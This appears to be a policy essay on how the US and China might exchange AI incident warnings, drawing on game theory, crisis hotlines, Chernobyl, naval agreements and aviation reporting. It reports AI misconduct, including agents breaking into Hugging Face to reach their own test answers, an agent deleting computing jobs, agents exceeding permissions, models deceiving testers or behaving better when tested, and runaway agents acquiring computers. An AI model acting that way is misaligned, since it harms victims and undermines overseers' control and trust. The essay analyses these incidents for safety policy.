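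It is debatable how decisive the AI race is. Decisiveness should be high if the next model is mostly a larger version of the last one, and low if success depends on finding a new idea. Sheehan notes that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power than Americans have, so the better-equipped side may not always win. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned policymakers against hype about rapid progress, because experts thought human-level AI was still decades away. AI has advanced much faster than those experts expected, which by the paper's reasoning probably makes it more dangerous for rivals to learn that they are close.

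Guest and Williams put limited weight on either model. Both models assume that each developer is a single actor that consistently calculates its own interests. Guest and Williams consider ordinary national security a much firmer reason for caution than any effect on the race.

### News of danger and news of progress

The race models cover news about who is ahead, while an incident warning is mainly about how dangerous a technique is. In the models, every team already knows exactly how much risk it takes when it cuts precautions, so such a warning would add nothing. The nearest equivalent is a variation in which Emery-Xu and colleagues increase the average damage from a disaster. States then choose at least as much safety as before, and usually more. A warning that convinced both governments that a failure would be worse than they had thought should have a similar effect. A good warning would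 also make safety easier for the recipient to achieve by showing it what to fix, an effect that neither model includes.

A warning often reveals the sender's progress too. A foreign laboratory that read OpenAI's news in September 2026 could learn to check its own network filters, but it could also see the pause in OpenAI's training as a chance to catch up. Guest and Williams describe subtler clues. If a developer suddenly tightens its precautions or starts testing for one particular danger, a rival may infer that the developer's latest model is much more capable.

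A warning's effect on a rival that is behind is hard to predict. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader, so a warning that helped it catch up could lead it to use the technology sooner. *The IAEA Solution* presents a model with a more hopeful result. A leader can sometimes share discoveries in exchange for the laggard's promise to stay out of one kind of technology, and both sides have reason to keep the bargain. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, this works only if the gap between the two falls within certain ranges. The US–China texts of September contain no such bargain.

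Withholding information can also make a race worse. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume it has none. Guest and Williams suspect that governments with little information tend to overestimate their rivals, because security agencies plan for the worst case. They admit, though, that many governments underestimated ChatGPT.

Delayed disclosure can help with the race problem. The sender describes the dangerous behaviour at once but holds back whatever shows its progress, such as the model's name, its test scores and the length of any pause in training. It can release those details months later, when rivals can learn little from them about who is ahead. A laboratory in Hangzhou doesn't need to know how good an American model is at mathematics to check whether its own agents can get through a filter. The method fails when the ability is itself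 the danger, because a useful warning that a model has learned to break into banks also reveals that ability.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, is less worried about the September agreement. Lonergan treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other, and argues that they would neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of AI power. That seems right about the channel itself, but a careless message sent through it could still help one side catch up.

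### Propaganda, false alarms and targeting

A rival government may want to misuse even a carefully worded warning. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cautioned against an AI channel because he doubted that Beijing could be trusted, according to Semafor. The Republican senator James Lankford supported talks.

The simplest misuse of a warning is propaganda. If Washington privately told Beijing that an American agent had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing could publish the message as proof that American AI is unsafe, perhaps while promoting Chinese models in Brazil or Indonesia. American officials might do the same with a Chinese admission, since Bessent was already calling Chinese models dangerous on television in November. American developers have published so many embarrassing incidents that Beijing would gain little from one more. Chinese developers publish less, so they have more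 to lose from a private admission. Either government could protect itself by telling the other first and publishing its own account a few days later, which would leave the recipient no secret to expose.

A false or exaggerated alarm could also slow a competitor down. If a frightening warning from abroad could produce a pause like OpenAI's in September, a rival would have a strong motive to send one. Some American proposals give Beijing grounds for suspicion. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying that safety agreements should probably place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The sender's motives matter less if the warning includes a test that the recipient can run on its own models before deciding whether to stop anything.

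Governments could also use safety talks to bargain for something else. Sheehan fears that China might offer to do more on safety in return for looser chip controls, and says that the United States should walk away if that is all Chinese officials want. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends that the United States talk but sign nothing. It objects that the Treasury, which leads the American side, lacks the expertise to set technical norms. That could also make warnings risky, because an official who doesn't understand a technique may not notice that a message reveals it.

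Targeting is the most serious misuse, and at least one former American official has spoken openly about exploiting what such talks reveal. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July 2026 for an AI dialogue with China because it would show Americans China's "successes and failures". Without it, Chu said, they would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu doesn't speak for the government, but a Chinese official who read those remarks would have good reason to hesitate before describing a failure at a Chinese power company.

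Guest and Williams give a similar example. If a country reveals that the AI systems in its critical infrastructure are unreliable, its rivals will know where to attack. A report about the agent that misread a water sensor would interest few ordinary hackers, but it might interest a military planning to disrupt a city, because its planners would learn which reading to fake.

The sender can protect itself by making repairs before it warns the rival. For example, its water companies could install a second sensor before the rival learns that agents rely on a single faulty one. The rival's own water companies remain exposed in the meantime. A two-day delay may be tolerable, but if the sender has to retrain a model for weeks, the same accident could happen abroad before the warning arrives. The sender could warn sooner by leaving out the names of the organisations at risk, since a water company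 in Shenzhen needs to know about the sensor but not which American town had the problem.

### Sending the remedy without the fault

A sender can also say what to do without saying why, as the NSA did with encryption. During the Cold War, the United States gave Moscow basic designs for nuclear locks. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. For AI agents, the equivalent might be advice to disconnect test machines from outside software libraries. A Chinese laboratory could follow that advice without learning which American model had escaped or how.

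A remedy often reveals the fault it fixes, as software patches do. A change in training that stops a model from deceiving its testers could show a rival what sort of deception the developer had found.

The recipient may also distrust an unexplained remedy. If the US government sent a Chinese laboratory code or training data and refused to say what it was for, the laboratory would have to consider that it might contain a backdoor. Advice the laboratory can carry out with its own tools avoids this problem. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* describes a related difficulty with the 2015 cyber agreement, under which neither government trusted the other to judge "intent". Advice about isolating test machines doesn't require anyone to judge why an earlier test went wrong.

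Finally, a remedy can make a risky product usable. Suppose a Chinese developer has held back a powerful agent because it keeps exceeding its permissions. An American fix would make the agent safer, but it might also let the developer sell it or the Chinese military use it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, had a similar effect. It gave developers better control over their models and also made the models more useful to customers. Guest and Williams would therefore begin with safety methods that add little to what a model can do, such as anomaly detection. A monitor that raises an alarm when an agent contacts a machine outside its test could stop a break-in in either country without making any model better at hacking.

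## Would a rival answer a warning and believe it?

A warning is useless if the rival government doesn't answer or thinks it is a trick. Governments have kept emergency lines to their rivals since 1963, so there is a long record of whether they answer. It is harder to observe whether they believe what they hear, but simple game theory shows why an honest warning can fail to convince them.

### The record of crisis lines

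During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments opened a direct link the next year. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, which gave each side time to read a message carefully before replying. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that they used the link dozens of times during the Cold War. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin sent the first crisis message on the opening day of the 1967 Arab–Israeli war.

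American officials hoped for something similar with Beijing. The two governments agreed on a line between their presidents in April 1998 and on another between their defence ministries, the Defense Telephone Link, in February 2008. China doesn't object to hotlines as such, and it opened one with Moscow in May 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. But in most crises with the United States, Chinese officials have been slow to answer or have not answered at all:

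| Year | Crisis | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin takes President Clinton's call six days after the bombing |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The US ambassador gets a first meeting after about 12 hours |
| 2009 | Chinese ships surround an American surveillance ship | Officials talk after about 24 hours |
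| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | Nobody appears to use the defence line |
| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | The defence line works |
| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | The US defence secretary and top general cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses the US defence secretary's call |

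Accounts differ on whether anyone used the presidential line in 2001. Pacific Forum (2022) says that nobody did and that the silence lasted 24 hours. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the line went unanswered.

The defence line normally requires 48 hours' notice, but a crisis annex, which the USC US-China Institute reproduces, lets either side request a call without notice in an emergency. The other side should then reply in writing within 24 hours, and it can offer a different officer if the one requested is unavailable. The common claim that the line requires 48 hours' notice, which Elmgren and Koh also repeat, is therefore incomplete, and the notice rule didn't prevent a conversation in 2022 or 2023. The annex is voluntary, though, and a reply within 24 hours could still come too late if an AI agent does its damage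 in an hour.

David Sedney, who negotiated the defence line for the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that Chinese officials answered test calls and thanked Americans for holiday greetings, but were very reluctant to use the line for anything of substance (Fortune (2023)). Successful tests of an AI incident channel would therefore be weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a real warning.

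### Why Beijing stays silent

The Chinese scholar Wu (2008), in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*, gives different reasons for the silences of 1999 and 2001. In 1999 China's leaders believed the bombing was deliberate. They wanted a formal apology, an investigation and punishment for those responsible, but American officials at first offered only "regret" and defended the wider air campaign. Jiang took Clinton's call after Clinton had publicly apologised and signed the embassy's book of condolence.

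In 2001 China's leaders soon concluded that the collision was an accident, but they were slow to respond. It was a Sunday, they were away from Beijing planting trees, and officials needed time to collect the facts and agree on a position. China had no permanent crisis staff at the top, so the most senior party leaders had to meet first. Wu thinks the foreign ministry could at least have called back sooner to say that the American crew was safe.

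Freeman and McFarland describe a broader Chinese objection, that hotlines are "seatbelts for speeders". On this view, a hotline makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, which Beijing wants them to stop doing. Hu Bo of Peking University adds that China is militarily weaker than the United States and so can't be as open when negotiating and setting up crisis lines. Junior Chinese officials also risk accusations of foreign influence if they talk to Americans before the leadership has decided what to say.

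American explanations put more weight on tactics. In Freeman and McFarland's reading, Chinese military writing treats a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick phone call might waste that chance. Elmgren and Koh see the silence of 2022 as part of a wider display of displeasure. Wu thinks American behaviour made matters worse. In 2001 President Bush publicly demanded the crew's return, and the Pentagon moved three destroyers closer to the Chinese island where the plane had landed.

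The exception in the table is encouraging for AI warnings. In autumn 2020 Beijing feared that President Trump might start a conflict before the election, and General Mark Milley called to say that this would not happen. Retired officers and other unofficial contacts had already told the Pentagon about these fears. Beijing wanted the information and did not have to do anything in return, whereas the attempted call in 2023 came just after Washington had shot down a Chinese balloon. A warning that Chinese AI agents may share a fault with American ones would be more like the 2020 call. If an American agent had already damaged something in China, Beijing might want an apology first, as it did in 1999. In either case, the Chinese engineers who could understand the message would probably need permission to reply.

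### Moscow answered and denied it

The United States had a different experience with Russia in 2016. In 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin had agreed to use a link between their countries' nuclear risk reduction centres for formal questions about cyber incidents, according to The American Presidency Project. The link dates from 1987 and is separate from the leaders' hotline. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the White House used the link to complain about hacking aimed at state election systems.

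The message was partly a threat. According to NBC Philadelphia, it said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace and that Washington would hold Russia to it. Lawfare recounts that an American official said using this particular link "was part of the messaging". Russian officials had often complained that Washington ignored the official channels, and using the link removed that excuse.

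Moscow replied, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later counted eight messages, four from each side, of which only three had any substance. The Americans sent technical details of the hacking. The Russians denied any connection with it and said they had been victims of some of the same activity. According to CyberScoop, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the activity seemed to have declined. Any decline is weak evidence that the messages worked, because Obama had already warned Putin in person and the US government had publicly accused Russia on 7 October.

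### An honest warning that sounds like a trick

Suppose two AI developers in rival blocs are about to train agents with the same new method. Each can go fast or be careful. A developer that goes fast gains 10 and the other loses 10, because customers switch. But each developer that goes fast has an accident with probability *q*, and an accident makes both sides lose 100. One developer, the sender, has tested the method and knows *q*. Its rival thinks there is a 20% chance that *q* is 0.30 and an 80% chance that it is 0.02.

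The rival's best estimate of *q* is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.076. If it goes fast, it expects to lose 7.6 from accidents and gain 10, so it goes fast. If it knew that *q* was 0.30, it would expect to lose 30 and gain 10, so it would be careful.

A sender that finds *q* to be 0.30 would like to tell the rival so. But consider what each side stands to gain or lose:

| | *q* = 0.30 | *q* = 0.02 |
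|---|---|---|
| A developer's gain from going fast itself | −20 | 8 |
| The sender's gain if the rival is careful | 40 | 12 |

The second row adds the 10 in lost business that the sender avoids to the expected loss from the rival's accidents (30 or 2). The total is positive in both columns, so the sender wants the rival to slow down whether or not the method is dangerous. A rival that understands this will expect the same warning in either case and learn nothing from it. It will therefore go fast, which leaves both sides worse off if the danger is real.

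Economists call such messages "cheap talk", meaning that they are free to send and the receiver can't check them. In the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, messages can convey more the closer the two sides' interests are, and they convey nothing once those interests are too far apart. In the example, the rival could believe a warning without proof if the sender wanted caution only when the danger was real. Suppose the rival's speed were worth 5 to the sender, perhaps because the sender supplied its chips, instead of minus 10. A successful false alarm would then leave the sender 3 worse off, while a true one would still be worth 25, so the rival could believe the warning. Water companies in two countries don't compete for customers, so a message between them about a faulty sensor should be easier to believe than one between rival AI laboratories.

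A sender might pause its own work to show that it is serious. When *q* is 0.30 it loses nothing by pausing, because it would want to stop anyway. When *q* is 0.02 it loses 8. But if the rival believes it and slows down too, the sender gains 12, so pausing is worthwhile even as a bluff. A laboratory in Hangzhou would therefore have reason to doubt even an American competitor that really had stopped training. However, the laboratory might not lose much by believing the competitor. If both go fast when *q* is 0.02, each loses 4 on average, and if both stop, neither loses anything. But the laboratory would be tempted to carry on alone and gain 8.

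A sender can make its warning more believable by pausing for longer. Suppose it stops alone at first, and the rival then joins it but resumes as soon as the sender does. A liar loses 8 in every month of its own pause, including the shared months, and gains 12 in each month when both have stopped. It therefore loses overall if its time alone is more than half as long as the shared pause. But the rival keeps going fast during that time, so the accident may happen before the warning becomes believable.

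The rival doesn't need proof, though. It will be careful once its estimate of *q* exceeds 0.10, which happens when it raises its estimate of the chance of real danger from 20% to above about 29%. Evidence would be enough if it were 1.6 times as likely to appear when the danger is real as when it isn't. Even a bare warning would be enough if the rival thought there was at least a 38% chance that the sender could not lie, for instance because the law in the sender's country punished false reports. The numbers are invented, and real developers don't know *q* so exactly, but a fairly small amount of checkable evidence can matter a lot when the receiver is close to changing its mind.

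### Giving the rival something to check

The sender can supply a test that the rival runs on its own model. Suppose models trained by a dangerous method fail the test 90% of the time and others fail it 10% of the time. If the rival initially sees a 20% chance that its method is dangerous, one failure raises that to 69% and a pass lowers it to about 3%. The rival doesn't have to trust the sender's account of the accident, because the result concerns the rival's own model. It may worry that the sender designed a test that every model fails, but it can check by running the test on an older model it knows well. The test is less useful if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual, and it can't establish what happened in a past incident.

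A report of a past incident is easier to believe when some of the evidence comes from someone other than the developer. *Deviant Machines* (2026) rates confidence in who acted in the AI incidents of 2026, and why. For the Hugging Face break-in, the evidence comes from OpenAI, the victim's own investigation and the evaluator METR. The paper gives high confidence that an AI agent did it, but only medium confidence in the explanation of why, which people still dispute. Only Anthropic has described another case, in which an unmonitored agent deleted computing jobs inside the company, and the paper's confidence there is medium for who acted and low for why.

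Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), it published a 23-page account of the break-in in late July, alongside a seven-point update from OpenAI, so readers could compare the two. OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks. But CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research are all American, and CrowdStrike often accuses Chinese state hackers by name. Beijing would probably give more weight to a victim's records, especially if the victim were Chinese.

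The third kind of support is a record of accurate reports. In the example, a successful lie gains the sender 12. Being believed is worth 40 when the danger is real, which happens one time in five, so it is worth an average of 8 per occasion. A lie that the rival is certain to discover therefore loses the sender more than it gains if it ruins the sender's credibility on two or more later occasions. If the rival would discover only half of such lies, the sender would need to expect at least four later occasions for lying to be a net loss.

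A lie about risk is hard to detect. If a sender says that a method causes accidents 30% of the time and the rival uses it once without trouble, that proves little, since a true warning would still leave a 70% chance of no accident. The rival would need about seven uneventful runs for the evidence against the warning to reach ten to one. And if the rival takes the advice and nothing goes wrong, it can't tell whether the warning was false or the precautions worked. A sender can build a record of honesty faster with small facts that the other side can check, such as the name of a faulty software package or when an agent reached the internet.

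Developers' corrections in 2026 suggest that a first message should report what happened and leave the cause open, because it is then less likely to need a correction that damages the sender's record. When Anthropic revised its account of its test break-ins in September, it changed its explanation of why Claude had acted as it did. *Deviant Machines* points out that the company never changed its account of who had acted. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief on military AI, similarly argues that trust between states should rest on clear claims and evidence, and calls for joint verification by the United States and China.

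### When an accident looks like an attack

The hardest message for a rival to believe may be that the sender caused harm by accident. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the US government explained that its planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. According to Wu, Beijing suspected a plot by "rogue elements" in the American military and intelligence services. It never accepted the explanation, although it eventually stopped pressing the matter. Wu thinks Beijing may have reached its conclusion too soon.

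Everybody knew whose bombs they were, but when an AI agent breaks into a company, the victim may not know whose agent it is. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived machines, with its control system on public internet services. The company didn't know which model was behind the agent, and it informed the police. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company had not publicly blamed anyone. OpenAI came forward the next day. If the victim had been a company in Shenzhen, Chinese investigators might have concluded during those five days that only a foreign state could have carried out the attack.

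The victims of an AI agent may not know who is running it, even when its task is harmless. In an example from *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a badly configured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's service, and that company can see the traffic but not the account behind it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that investigators can at first trace a runaway agent to the laboratory that built it, but that this becomes harder once the agent has acquired its own computers.

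Tracing the agent still doesn't show that anyone ordered the attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats whose system acted, who deployed it, and who gave the command as separate questions. It cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. According to the manual, the fact that an attack came from a government's computers is usually not enough to attribute it to that state. In a crisis, though, a government may not wait for evidence that meets this legal standard.

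Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, simulated such a crisis in four exercises at RAND with 50 participants, including former senior officials, who played the US president's top security advisers. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Players said an attack by China would be an act of war, and the United States should then prepare to stop a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a runaway AI was responsible, they wanted Beijing's immediate help to lock down networks. They thought the two responses were incompatible.

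A week later in the scenario, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. Across the exercises, players asked for a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and for a back channel to Beijing set up in advance. Some measures, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, made sense whoever was to blame. The exercises show how American officials might reason, but not whether Beijing would have believed a message from Washington, because nobody played the Chinese side.

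Elmgren and Koh would keep disputes about attribution out of an AI incident channel and have clearly hostile acts by states handled elsewhere. That would help the channel survive a quarrel, but when an agent has escaped, the most useful message a government can send is that the agent is its own. In saying so, it takes the blame for its own laboratory and accuses nobody else.

A spy could also claim that an attack was an accident, so the sender needs to offer something a spy would withhold. It could list every entry point the agent used, every password it took and every machine it still occupied, with times the victim can check against its own records. A spy who handed over that list would lose the access the operation was meant to gain, while an honest developer wants the agent out anyway. The agent's choice of target may also help. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how OpenAI's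 models worked their way to the database that held the answers to their own test, which would be of little use to an intelligence service. The list is most convincing if it arrives before the victim has found the entry points itself, because after that a spy would lose little by sending it.

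## How did rivals come to share accident warnings in other fields?

Rivals have often had to tell each other about embarrassing accidents. The Soviet Union took nearly three days to disclose the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and the delay led to an international treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents. Rival navies, airlines and satellite operators have also found ways to share accident warnings, with mixed results.

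### Chernobyl

An explosion destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine early on Saturday 26 April 1986. The radioactive cloud had reached Vilnius by Sunday, but Moscow warned nobody abroad.

At about 10 on Monday morning, the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection heard that workers leaving the Forsmark power station, north of Stockholm, had set off radiation alarms. Forsmark's managers evacuated everyone the plant could spare. A research centre 200 km down the coast soon reported high readings too, as did Finland and Denmark. The institute's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes how scientists found the source. Sweden's defence research institute had a network of sensitive air filters to check whether other countries were obeying nuclear test bans. The defence institute heard about Forsmark at 12:15 and analysed the latest filter from Stockholm. The mix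 of radioactive elements pointed to a reactor accident, and the scientists used wind records to trace the air back to Soviet territory. By about 1 pm they had a list of five possible sites, including Chernobyl.

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded, Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that there had been no accident, according to *Swedes in the States*. *They didn’t want to believe that the irreparable had happened* reports that Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden threatened to go to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Soviet news agency TASS issued a brief statement that evening.

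The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, also met that Monday. In a working record of the meeting, published by the National Security Archive as *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), Mikhail Gorbachev called for a quick announcement. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Nobody in the record mentions Sweden, so the Swedish threat may have mattered less than it seemed in Stockholm. Andrei Gromyko suggested sending special information to "our friends" who had bought Soviet reactor equipment. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public should come first. Gromyko's was the only proposal at the meeting to warn other countries whose reactors might have the same fault, and it covered only friendly ones.

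In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals. The fallout stayed inside the Soviet Union, and the government did not admit the accident for more than thirty years. The CIA learned of it within a few years but did not disclose it either. RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark* (1986), an American-funded broadcast, mentioned Kyshtym and reported Western observers' view that the Soviet government might have hidden Chernobyl as well if the radiation had not reached Scandinavia.

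The first explanation of the Chernobyl accident was wrong, as was Anthropic's first explanation of an incident in July 2026. The official who briefed the Politburo said that the staff had followed regulations and that hydrogen had probably exploded. In August 1986, Soviet specialists gave a long and unusually frank account in Vienna that mostly blamed the operators. In 1992 an IAEA advisory group put much more of the blame on the reactor's design. A reactor of the same type near Leningrad had suffered a serious accident in 1975. The Soviet nuclear industry kept the details from the operators at Chernobyl, so a better link between Moscow and Stockholm would not have helped them.

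### The 1986 convention

On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments meeting at the IAEA adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It came into force a month later and now has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

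The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986, reproduced by the Centre for International Law) requires a country to report an accident that has released radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release could cross a border and matter for safety in another country. The duty therefore begins before anyone abroad suffers harm. The country must "forthwith" tell the IAEA, and any state the accident may affect, what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send whatever it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own protective measures. The cause can be "assumed or established", so a government can report before it is sure why the accident happened. It can also mark details as confidential.

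Every party to the convention must name a contact point that is available around the clock. The US–China texts on AI from September 2026 contain none of this. But the convention has no penalties either, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it on the first day while rejecting its binding dispute-settlement procedure. Rivals could agree on detailed duties because nobody could take them to court for a breach.

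Two signatories thought the reporting duties were too narrow. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a collection of signatories' declarations, records Italy's objection that the duties should also cover accidents with purely domestic effects. An operator with a similar reactor could learn as much from a domestic accident as from Chernobyl. India was disappointed that the convention left out nuclear weapons. Article 3 allows governments to report other nuclear accidents, including military ones, but doesn't require it. India signed because the five recognised nuclear powers had promised to report all accidents. Britain put its promise on military accidents in writing, and in November the Resident Representative of China to the IAEA (1986) confirmed that China would voluntarily report other accidents whose effects might cross a border.

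In early October 1986 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire off Bermuda, and Gorbachev told President Reagan within about a day. The US Navy would probably have found out anyway.

The convention has worked best when a government had little to hide. After the Fukushima accident of 11 March 2011, the IAEA alerted other international organisations the same day, according to IAEA slides (2012). But IAEA experts said Tokyo had failed to implement the agency's convention on nuclear emergencies, according to an AFP report, *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*, although that description could equally fit a sister treaty on assistance. Ukraine has kept the IAEA informed about its nuclear plants since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

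Russia's record since Chernobyl is worse. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. The levels were low enough for a lawyer to argue that Russia had no duty to report it. In August 2019, an explosion during a Russian weapons test in the Arctic killed at least five nuclear specialists. Russia said little about it, and within days several Russian stations in the network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data. Detection from abroad puts pressure on a government to explain an accident, but the government can resist if it is willing to look dishonest.

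### What the plant operators tell each other

The companies that run reactors wanted to hear about much smaller events than the convention covers. In May 1989 they met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, with regional centres there and in Atlanta, Paris and Tokyo. Its members, who include American, Russian and Chinese operators, send in reports of faults and close calls, and the association passes them to the other members but not to the public. Engineers from one country also inspect plants in another and share their findings only with the operator.

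Nuclear operators' interests are unusually easy to reconcile. An American power company loses no customers when a Chinese plant runs more safely, but it may lose its licence to build if that plant melts down. The year after Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and their government closed the country's reactors. AI developers could also lose public support because of a competitor's disaster, but unlike these power companies, they compete for the same customers. Because nuclear operators keep the reports they share secret, outsiders can't tell how many events they leave out.

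Export rules can make it harder even for business partners to help each other with safety problems. In June 2021 Framatome, a French company that helped run the Taishan nuclear plant in southern China, asked the US government for permission to use American expertise on a problem with damaged fuel rods. The plant's Chinese majority owner was on the US Entity List of restricted foreign organisations. Framatome described an "imminent radiological threat", apparently to qualify for an emergency exemption. Chinese officials said that only about five of more than 60,000 rods were damaged and that no radiation had escaped. If so, the 1986 convention on nuclear accident notification didn't require China to tell anyone. AI companies could likewise have to describe a problem in alarming terms before they are allowed to help fix it.

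### Weapons accidents and close calls at sea

Fifteen years before Chernobyl, American and Soviet leaders agreed to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) requires each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Each government must also notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or if there are signs of interference with those systems. It must also announce planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory towards the other country.

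This agreement is more about preventing misunderstanding than limiting damage, though it also requires a government to do its best to disarm or destroy a weapon involved in an accident. A government whose bomb has gone off by accident has a strong reason to call its rival first, to explain that it was not an attack. The nearest AI equivalent is an escaped agent that another country might mistake for a state attack. There appears to be no public record of either government reporting a possible detonation under the agreement, so nobody knows whether the other would have believed it. Launch notices, by contrast, have become routine, and even China gave Washington some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

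Encounters at sea gave rivals far more practice in sharing such information. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other and sometimes collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. According to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, it forbids ships to simulate attacks on each other or shine lights at each other's bridges, and requires ships on surveillance missions to keep a safe distance. The navies also agreed to exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their attachés, and to meet every year to review them.

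Naval officers ran these reviews with little publicity. They kept them going after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Both navies already knew the facts of most incidents, because each had a ship there. The meetings were worth having even in bad years because they gave each navy a chance to complain, hear the other captain's version and sort out which rules captains had misread.

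American and Chinese officers have held similar talks under a 1998 maritime safety agreement, but these have been easier to stop. China called them off after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024. The American and Soviet navies met all over the world, so both had crews to protect, whereas China mainly wants American ships to keep away from its coast.

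Agreements that leave more to discretion have fared worse with Russia too. The 1971 and 1972 agreements were still in force in January 2020, according to Russia Matters. In 2013, the United States and Russia also set up a working group on computer security and planned for their response teams to exchange signs of cyberattacks, but that work stopped during the Ukraine crisis that began in 2014.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

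The United States has also helped a rival guard against accidents. In the early 1960s, American engineers began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks, known as permissive action links, so that a rogue officer or a thief could not set them off. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, since Soviet missiles were aimed at the United States, and a Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech in December 1962.

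Later locks were more elaborate and built more deeply into the weapons. Chinese weapons scientists reportedly showed interest in them in the 1990s, but the United States decided not to share them. A detailed explanation could have revealed something about how American warheads worked, and fear of Chinese espionage was growing. The general idea of a lock had been easy to share, but that became hard once the locks were finished designs. AI safeguards may also become harder to share as they develop, which suggests offering them to a rival early, while they are still simple.

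### Airliners

Aviation learns more from near misses than most industries, and part of its system grew out of a warning that one airline didn't share with others. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

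The US aviation regulator then set up a confidential reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over the scheme in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes the lessons, and people who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. China also has a confidential scheme, which belongs to the same international group as NASA's.

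Annex 13 to the main international aviation treaty sets the rules for investigating crashes. The country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation, but the countries of the airline and the manufacturer may send investigators. The investigation's only aim is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that Annex 13 also applies this no-blame principle to near misses.

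An American investigator quoted two of the Annex's rules in an email to a Chinese counterpart. The email is in *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA* (2024), from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The rules say that visiting investigators must hand over all the relevant information they have and may not reveal findings without the consent of the country leading the investigation. A government can therefore let a rival's experts join an investigation without giving up control of what is made public.

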